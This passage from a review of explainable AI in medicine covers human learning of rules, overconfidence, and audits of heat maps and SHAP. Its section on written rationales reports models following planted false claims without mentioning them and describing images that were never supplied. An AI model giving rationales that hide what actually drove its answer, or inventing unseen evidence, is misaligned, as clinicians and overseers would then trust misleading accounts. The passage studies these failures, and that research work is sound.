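Rules that depend on whether two cues match are especially hard to learn. In *Bounded hypothesis testing underlying human learning of probabilistic rules*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) used only two cues with two values each, which gave four combinations. Participants quickly mastered linear rules but struggled with matching rules, even after being shown which rules were possible. Chen and colleagues suggest that people move from one hypothesis to a neighbouring one as evidence comes in, and that few such steps lead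 to the matching rule. They also trained small neural networks, and those with limited capacity also failed on the matching rule if their training environment was biased.

A matching rule is an extreme interaction, in which each cue reverses the effect of the other. A cue can have a Shapley value of zero despite this reversal, so feature attributions can fail to show the rules that people find hardest to work out from cases.

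Other non-linear rules can be easy to learn. In one task, people saw lines of different lengths and angles and had to learn how long their response to each should last. They learned this relatively easily when the correct duration was a function of the length multiplied by a function of the angle. When the two functions were added instead, people at first made systematic errors, as if they expected multiplication, and the errors shrank with practice. This goes against the more common finding that people learn additive rules more easily.

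The difference may arise because multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms. A multiplicative rule is non-linear, but each input always moves the answer in the same direction. No change of scale can turn a matching rule into a sum, because the direction of one input's effect depends on the other input. If this is right, clinicians should find it easier to learn that one finding strengthens another than that one finding reverses another. But none of these experiments involved patients, and the participants always found out the right answer straight away, which a doctor on a ward often doesn't.

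### Overrated understanding

People also misjudge how much they have understood. Rozenblit and Keil, who named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, asked participants to rate how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated their understanding again. The later ratings were lower. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

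*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers one explanation, that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Similarly, a nurse who knows what to do when a sepsis alert goes off could feel that she knows how the score behind it works.

Training doesn't necessarily protect against the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite earlier work in which university graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. In Gaviria and Corredor's own experiment, 255 students rated their understanding of historical events, some while under time pressure and holding a difficult pattern in memory. The extra load had no direct effect on the size of the illusion, but students who did worse on the memory task tended to show a larger illusion, so it is unclear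 whether being busy makes the problem worse.

In three preregistered experiments, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*) found that people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, afterwards also gave lower ratings of their understanding of things they had not explained, such as how snow forms. This casts doubt on the usual account of the illusion, which is that trying to explain something exposes the gaps in one's knowledge of it. The lower ratings may partly reflect a general loss of confidence. If hospital staff rate their understanding of a model lower after a training exercise, that is therefore weak evidence that they have found the particular gaps in what they know about it.

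Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people using SHAP. The model was a random forest, an ensemble of 100 decision trees, that predicted from seven inputs whether a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests in which colours showed the Shapley value of each entry. They could call up other requests, or invent one and see the prediction for it. The 107 participants in the online version rated their understanding on a seven-point scale at each stage:

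| Stage | Average self-rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After a test on eight prediction questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

On the test, participants got an average of 2.66 questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The explanations had made them feel that they understood more, and their ratings of their understanding changed little after they wrote an account of the model or took the test. Seeing their results lowered those ratings to below where they had been before any explanation. In a second version, a moderator guided 40 people through the study by video call. They spent more than twice as long exploring the table but still got an average of only 2.85 questions right. This time, writing the account lowered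 their average rating from 4.60 to 3.95.

Everyone in the study saw the Shapley values before the test, so the scores don't show whether the values helped. But people can rate their understanding just above the middle of the scale, defined as knowing the relative importance of the inputs, and still have very little ability to predict what the model will do.

### Predicting a model on new cases

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers need a comparison group that learns about the model without it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, made this comparison for heat maps with 1,150 online participants. In the training phase, everyone saw pictures with the model's answers, and some people also saw heat maps. They then predicted the model's answers for new pictures without any heat maps. Removing the maps matters because an explanation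 can give away the answer, and people could then predict correctly without having learned anything about the model.

Whether heat maps helped people predict a model's answers depended on the task. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third session, people who had trained without heat maps predicted its answers correctly 63% of the time, compared with 84% for those who had trained with the best of six heat-map methods. On a task with leaves that laypeople find hard to classify, the scores were 79% without heat maps and 80% to 86% with them. The third task used everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection, half of which the model had misclassified. People scored 59% without heat maps and 54% to 63% with them, so the maps made essentially no difference. The lowest score came from the method that had worked best on the huskies.

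A separate group trained with maps that marked only eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the model. On the huskies, they did no better than the group without maps, so the gain from the real heat maps came from information about the model rather than from having something to look at. The heat maps probably helped because "it goes by the background" is a one-sentence rule that a few maps are enough to suggest. The ImageNet failures probably had no such rule. Colin and colleagues also found that the standard measures of faithfulness didn't predict which heat maps would help people. Measures of how complex a map was, or how hard it was to tell what it was pointing to, were better predictors.

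Other studies also had mixed results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that Hase and Bansal tested several kinds of explanation and found that only one, LIME on tabular data, improved people's ability to predict a model's behavior. Another team in the survey found that none of its explanations did better than showing example images from each class. The survey also found that explanations more consistently raised people's sense of their own understanding, which fits what Chromik and colleagues saw with SHAP.

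Predicting the output is a demanding test, and researchers also use others. *Conversational Explanations* (2025), for instance, measured non-experts' comprehension by having them use explanations to choose between models. A doctor can read a risk score off the screen, so she may not need to predict it, but she does need to notice when it is badly wrong, which is a separate skill.

### Visible weights and large mistakes

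Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both skills in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied the model's presentation by using either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and by showing or hiding its weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose the weights and apartments so that, with one exception, the two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from the presentation.

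In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split at random among these four groups and a fifth that had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new apartments, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw two weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw all eight were the worst, behind even the groups that saw none, although the full list described the model exactly. Presumably few participants did the arithmetic, while those without weights relied on a rough impression from the practice round. The researchers had not planned to compare the eight-weight group with the others, but the second experiment gave the same result.

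People shown the visible two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people shown the hidden eight-input model, although they reported slightly more confidence in it (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale). On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. The model had no interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms, so it added $350,000 for every bathroom, even though a third bathroom is worth little in a one-bedroom apartment. One of the two was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, so the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to its predicted price. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. The other was a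 real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model made the best estimates of its price, and those with visible weights made worse estimates than those with hidden weights.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused participants, and the main results held. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about any model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction m, using the formula

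weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |m − first estimate|

A value of 1 means adopting the prediction, and 0.5 means moving halfway toward it. The simple visible model and the complex hidden one had about the same influence. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the large mistakes.

Two changes might explain this. Participants had first looked at each apartment by themselves, when they might notice the odd number of bathrooms. At the end, they also saw their own first estimate. Earlier participants had instead seen their guess of the model's prediction, which may have pulled their answers towards that guess. The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, left out the guessing step. The harm from visible weights came back, so the guesses can't have been the whole cause. For the unusual apartments, half the participants also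 saw a message in red saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Their estimates improved, and no longer differed significantly between those who could see the weights and those who couldn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. The experiments fit this but don't measure attention directly, and "overload" seems a strong word for two weights, well under Halford's limit. The weights may instead have drawn people's attention away from the apartment. The researchers found the model's weakness by reading its weights, so they knew to invent an apartment with too many bathrooms. The visible weights therefore helped people who had time and were looking for a flaw, but not people working through a series of cases.

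In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction. Those with two visible weights gave first estimates closer to the model's than the other groups did, apparently because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments. This matters for measuring reliance because a first estimate is supposed to show what a person thinks without advice, but the model may have already influenced it.

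The participants were laypeople who received a flat payment of between $1.00 and $2.50, and a wrong price harmed nobody. A doctor knows far more about patients than most people do about apartments, so she might notice the clinical equivalent of three bathrooms without a red message, but she may also have much less time. All the experiments used a linear model, so they didn't directly test how people handle visible interactions. Since a list of eight separate weights was already too much for participants, a longer list with interactions would be unlikely to do better.

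### Data scientists and explanation tools

If the difficulty were only a lack of training, data scientists should do much better. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each use one of two tools to examine a model that predicted income from census data. One tool displayed a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The other used SHAP to explain a gradient-boosted tree model with nearly the same accuracy.

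The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as happens when someone fills in missing values carelessly. This put a spike in the predictions at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Just one participant noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

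Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools, and asked what the chart axes meant. For the charts that explain a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half got it wrong, often because they mistook the score for the model's prediction. Describing an axis in words is a strict test, and people did better on multiple-choice questions about reading the charts, particularly with the readable model, which also took less mental effort. The comparison favours readable models, but the two groups saw different underlying models as well as different charts.

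About half the respondents saw charts on which the researchers had swapped the input names, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicion about it, and they rated it about equally ready for use. Many made up a story to fit what they saw. One, looking at swapped charts, explained why being married, white and college-educated would indicate a high income, and concluded that this made sense.

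Respondents with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model, though these analyses were exploratory and some of the correlations were weak. A doctor with mainly clinical experience would probably find it odd for a mortality model's predicted risk to jump at exactly 38, since no disease she knows of would cause this. She would be less likely to guess that the jump came from filling in missing ages with the average.

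## Audits of whether explanations match what medical models do

A person can read a chart correctly and still be wrong about the model, because the chart may misrepresent it. Researchers can check for this without a human decision-maker. They change the model or its input and see whether the explanation changes to match, or they compare the explanation with what experts have marked. Most of the classic audits tested heat maps and date from before 2025. Many of the newer ones test models that generate explanations in words.

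### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, works on convolutional networks, which pass small pattern-detecting filters over a picture. Each filter in the last layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The network combines these grids into a score for each diagnosis.

Take the score y for pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. For each feature map Aᵏ, Grad-CAM calculates how fast y would rise if the numbers in the grid rose, and averages this over the grid to get a weight αₖ. The heat in each cell is then

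heatᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 0 in those maps gets a heat of 2. A cell with values of 0 and 3 comes to −0.6, which the method sets to zero because negative values count against the diagnosis.

Software then stretches the grid over the image and adds colour. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) describes grids of 14 by 14 cells stretched over images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm across, about as wide as a fairly large lung nodule. The smooth edges of the coloured patches come from the stretching and carry no information about the model.

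### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrawing the map each time. Grad-CAM maps changed, as did maps of the plain gradient, which show how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same even when every weight was random.

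With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several layers had been randomized. The method multiplies the gradients by the input, so the picture shows through whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no model, produced images much like some of the heat maps.

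In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures, although the labels no longer had anything to do with the pictures.

These networks classified photographs, clothes and handwritten digits, and later work found that whether a method passes the test depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. When a picture shows a single object on a plain background, there may be little else for any map to highlight.

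Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the random-weights test on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM passed again, but so did the two methods that had failed in 2018. They may have passed because the standard was easy to meet. A method passed if randomising the weights changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would, and chest X-rays look broadly alike. A pass also shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it correctly shows which parts of the image mattered.

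### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues also measured how well eight heat-map methods located disease. They used 10,675 X-rays from a pneumothorax collection and 14,863 from a pneumonia collection, in which experts had marked the affected areas. For comparison, they averaged all the expert markings from the other X-rays into one fixed mask and applied it to every patient. They also trained separate networks specifically to mark the disease. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 is perfect:

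| What marks the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average mask for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that located disease better than the average mask, which ignores the patient's X-ray. Grad-CAM did about as well as the mask on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia. But XRAI failed the random-weights test on both collections, so it was among the methods that depended least on what the network had learned.

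Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and others outlined the same X-rays independently to show how much experts differ. The comparison covered only cases the network had diagnosed correctly. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the radiologists', and the hottest point on its map fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76%, and was generally wider for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's map overlapped with the reference more than the radiologists' outlines did.

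A poor match may mean that the map misrepresents a model that used the right region, or that it faithfully shows a model using the wrong one. Saporta and colleagues point out that their test can't distinguish between these two causes. For example, the network was excellent at recognising support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the map's hottest point was on the device only 36% of the time.

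Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, first established which region of the image the model used. They studied six models that answer written questions about X-rays. For each correct answer, an editing program removed the finding from the region experts had marked, then altered the rest of the picture. The researchers kept a case only if the first edit changed the model's answer and the second did not. This left 3,940 cases in which the edits had shown that the answer depended on the marked region.

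None of 11 existing methods found that region reliably. When the models answered directly, without written reasoning, the best overlaps on the three X-ray collections were 39%, 14% and 23%. The 39% and 23% overstate how well the method behind them worked, because it highlighted practically the whole picture. Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, blanks out named parts of the anatomy one at a time and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. Its overlaps were 54%, 15% and 33%. MedFocus could be expected to have some advantage, since the test cases were also chosen by altering regions. The selection also excludes every case in which the model used something outside the marked region, and these are the most important cases for a safety audit to find.

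Another test of faithfulness reveals an image bit by bit, starting with the parts the saliency map ranks highest, and records how soon the model's prediction recovers. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports that Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on one such measure for chest X-rays, while a random mask scored 0.683. Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused than those of the higher-scoring methods. The study advises caution about the measure, but the result is an equally good reason to be careful when judging maps by eye.

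### The right region for the wrong reason

Even a perfectly placed heat map doesn't show what the model responded to there. DenseNet-121, the network behind Saporta and colleagues' best results, has 1,024 feature maps in its last layer, and Grad-CAM adds up their contributions in each cell and displays only the total. One filter might respond to the edge of a collapsed lung and another to the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. If each adds the same amount in the same cell, a model that uses the lung edge and one that uses the tube get identical heat maps.

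The model that detects tubes would do well on an archive in which many patients had already been treated, but on a ward it would miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet. A doctor who sees the correct side of the chest highlighted can't tell which of the two models she is using.

### When methods disagree about one prediction

No expert can outline the part of a blood test that a risk score relied on, so explanations of tabular models lack even this imperfect standard. One alternative is to run several methods on the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often saw methods disagree. The interviews led to several measures of agreement, including:

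- *Feature agreement*: the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common.
- *Rank agreement*: the share that also have the same position in both lists.
- *Sign agreement*: the share that also push the prediction in the same direction.

Suppose one method lists lactate, pulse and age as the top three reasons for a sepsis alert, and another lists pulse, lactate and temperature. Their feature agreement is two-thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

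Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models of reoffending, credit risk, news topics and photographs. On news text, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Feature agreement there looked better, but the data had only seven inputs, so two random top-five lists would share 71% of their entries on average. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored regions, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and a gradient-averaging method, which scored pixels.

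In a follow-up survey, people who had worked with or studied such tools saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

None of these data were medical, but the same pattern has since appeared in a medical task. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five explanation methods on a language model that sorts medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME agreed more than any other pair, but their average agreement was only 0.31. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, the two methods shared eight of their ten top inputs but ordered them differently, and LIME's top input ranked eleventh in SHAP. The same method can also give different explanations when repeated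 on the same case, since LIME and the usual form of SHAP both rely on random samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP in such repeated runs.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of the methods compute different quantities, so their results should be expected to differ. For the earlier patient with two interacting findings, LIME can give each finding almost 50 points where SHAP gives 27.5, and neither figure is a mistake. The paper recommends checking that two methods use the same output, baseline and inputs before interpreting a difference between them. A developer can check this, but a nurse usually sees one list of top reasons, with no indication of which quantity it shows or that another method would have given a different list.

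### The COVID-19 X-ray models

Explanations too unreliable to support a decision about one patient can still help developers find a faulty model. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays very accurately. The teams had often taken the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another. Any visible difference between the sources, including in the letters technicians put on X-rays to mark left and right, therefore predicted whether an X-ray was positive. A network can use such a difference, called a shortcut, without detecting any disease.

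DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that COVID-19 detectors relied on shortcuts. Heat maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. The team also trained a network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, which exposed systematic differences between the two sets. The detectors performed worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The team warns that even a test at another hospital may not be enough, since the same shortcut may work there too.

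The heat maps raised suspicion here because they highlighted a letter beside the patient's shoulder, which can't be a sign of pneumonia. A map centred on the lungs wouldn't have shown whether the model was relying on signs of the disease. The developers could also look through many X-rays and test each suspicion by other means, which a doctor with one patient and one map can't do.

Some shortcuts, such as image sharpness, aren't confined to one part of an image, so a heat map is unlikely to reveal them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines the data rather than the model. It trains a detector for one possible shortcut and checks whether that detector can separate positive from negative cases. In COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, sharpness and contrast each predicted the label. Three collections curated by medical professionals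 had neither shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that the problem extends beyond COVID-19 and that adding more data doesn't necessarily fix it. The project offers developers free software that checks X-ray collections before training.

### Written rationales from language models

Unlike a heat map, a written rationale can state what the model supposedly found as well as where. But a language model produces its rationale the same way it produces any other text, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined its answer. Most tests of this change something in the question and check whether the answer and the rationale change together.

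*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models answered in steps, each supported by a quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

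This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can use a clue and still reach the same answer without it. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that single deletions give only a lower bound. They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, but the two rates are calculated from very different numbers of answers. ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only the eight questions it got wrong. Overall, deletions lowered every model's accuracy by one to five percentage points.

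Planted hints give clearer results because the researchers know what the model's explanation should mention. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. A model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat such a line as authoritative, but its explanation should then mention the line instead of giving only medical reasons.

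In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) did this on a much larger scale, with 8,627 questions. They added either a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the model's visible response mentioned the addition.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after a false claim | … after a bare assertion | Response omitted the false claim | … omitted the assertion |
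|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion was more persuasive than the invented evidence, and the responses mentioned it less. GPT-5.4 largely ignored the assertion when it was attributed to the patient, but often followed it when it was attributed to an authority or to nobody in particular. In a hospital, the equivalent might be an old misdiagnosis that staff have copied from note to note.

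A response that doesn't mention a planted sentence may still have been influenced by it. Among responses that didn't mention the false clinical claim, at most 15% had adopted the wrong option, so most had not used the claim. Among those that didn't mention the bare assertion, 61% to 88% had adopted the wrong option. Researchers dispute whether leaving out an influence makes a rationale unfaithful, since the steps it does give may still have contributed to the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this on 40 reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its response, from the smallest model. In each, the model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the planted sentence. They cut the trace short, attached the first part to the original question without the planted sentence, and let the model finish. The model often gave the planted answer again, which means the text carried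 the influence without stating it.

Across the three models, the traces omitted the planted sentence only 2% to 19% of the time, much less often than the responses did. When a second language model was told what to look for and given an open model's trace, it caught 78% of the corrupted answers, with false alarms on 5% of the others. It caught at most 32% when given only the responses. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so a clinician usually sees only the less informative text. But Linzmayer and Elhadad cite general-knowledge tests from 2025 in which even the full traces of reasoning models often disclosed a hint less than 20% of the time.

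Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, also used deletions, with six models and 150 exam questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong. They interpret this as a sign that correct answers often come from shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that a model's answer changes more easily when its confidence is low. Rewording the questions changed 30% of one model's answers and about half of another's, while deleting a cited concept changed 28% for both. For these two models, the score therefore doesn't show whether the cited concept mattered or the answer was just unstable.

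A model's written rationale about an image can have no basis in the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about pictures they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those based on real pictures. When asked for a diagnosis, Gemini 3 Pro often named serious conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack. Without any images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on standard image tests. *Hearsay* (2026) adds that diagnoses made without an image change with the patient's demographic details. If an X-ray fails to upload, the rationale may therefore give a doctor no clue that it is missing. Software can check more easily that an image arrived than that the model used it.

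### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

The question of faithfulness doesn't arise for a readable model, because the description is the model itself. The best-known medical case began in the 1990s, when a US research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a set of rules learned from the same records included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

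Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern and worried that it had learned others they couldn't see, so they chose logistic regression instead.

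Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. They used a generalised additive model, the sum of one-input curves described earlier, and added a few terms for pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + a few pair terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The fitting procedure builds each input's curve from many small decision trees that use only that input. It cycles through the inputs, so that each new tree corrects errors left by earlier ones. Each curve can be drawn as a graph, and each pair term as a coloured grid. The graph for asthma showed the lowered risk, and those for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain showed a similar effect. Doctors could correct such a term by redrawing its graph. Deleting asthma from the records would be less safe, because the model could still learn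 part of its effect from correlated inputs, such as other breathing problems.

A SHAP summary of an opaque model might well have revealed the asthma effect too. But the additive model's graphs are its actual calculation, so an auditor who has looked at every term has seen everything the model can do, and correcting a graph corrects the model. Somebody still has to recognise that a term is wrong. People who knew how hospitals treat asthma noticed the asthma effect, whereas most of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed let a strange spike pass.

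### Rudin's argument, on tables and on images

Rudin gives two main reasons against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. First, a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. Second, opaque models are often no more accurate than simple ones, so accepting flawed explanations often gains nothing. When many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. In her example from criminal justice, a few short rules about age and past offences predict rearrest about as well as a proprietary score.

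The first part is weaker than it seems, because a partial explanation can still answer a narrow question exactly, as with the antibiotic order in the sepsis alert. The audits support a more modest version of the argument, that some explanations are wrong and users can't tell which.

The second part is an empirical claim, and it holds up fairly well on tabular records. On Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, the additive model with pairs ranked patients slightly better than an opaque random forest (0.858 against 0.846, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Doctors already understand inputs such as age and blood pressure, so they can also understand a graph of each one. But a model with a readable form can still predict poorly, as Epic's logistic regression for sepsis did. It can also have too many graphs for anyone to review at the bedside, as with Caruana and colleagues' second model,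 which predicts hospital readmission from nearly 4,000 inputs.

The argument is harder to apply to images. A single pixel has no medical meaning, so a graph for each one would be useless. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new image with stored examples and add up the similarities, so that a doctor can see which past cases a prediction is based on. The doctor can follow the sum, but a neural network still calculates the similarities. The display may show that a shadow resembles one in an earlier X-ray without showing whether the match depends on the shadow's shape, its brightness or a tube that appears in the same place in both images.

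When the aim is to locate disease, Arun and colleagues instead recommend training a network to mark it directly. Such a network is as opaque as any other, but its outline of the disease is a claim about the patient rather than the model, so a radiologist can check it against the X-ray.

Rudin made her argument in 2018, and the debate now includes language models, which have no readable equivalent. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by about 50 researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) agree with her that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model interpretable. For models that remain opaque, they propose that domain experts test the predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the models' performance on that basis.

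## Experiments on explanations and reliance outside clinical decisions

A faithful explanation may not improve a person's decisions. To measure its effect, researchers usually have people answer questions before and after seeing advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did, and include some wrong advice. They randomly assign some participants to see an explanation with the advice and others to see the advice alone. Another group may get no advice.

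Most of these experiments use everyday tasks and people recruited online. This lets researchers test hundreds of people and control how often the advice is wrong, although mistakes have little consequence for the participants.

Some experiments skip the first answer, which rules out the two reliance measures, but researchers can still count how often people accept right advice and override wrong advice. In a yes-or-no task, these two shares determine accuracy:

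accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·o

Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of all advice, right or wrong. If the advice is right 75% of the time, accuracy gains 7.5 points from the right advice and loses 2.5 from the wrong advice, for a net rise of 5 points. Yet people have not become better at telling good advice from bad. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helped people judge the advice, unless the researchers also report what share of the right advice people accepted and what share of the wrong advice they overrode.

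### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that in earlier studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its explained advice. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with explained advice. The AI was 87.0% accurate by itself, so participants would have done better by copying it.

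Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the AI was. Some groups also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI or, for the logic questions, a short argument written by a person. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, so copying the AI would not earn it.

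On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate with the AI's advice and a confidence figure, compared with 84% for the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation, they were 88% accurate. On the other two tasks, people with advice were also more accurate than either people or the AI alone, and explanations again made no significant difference. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

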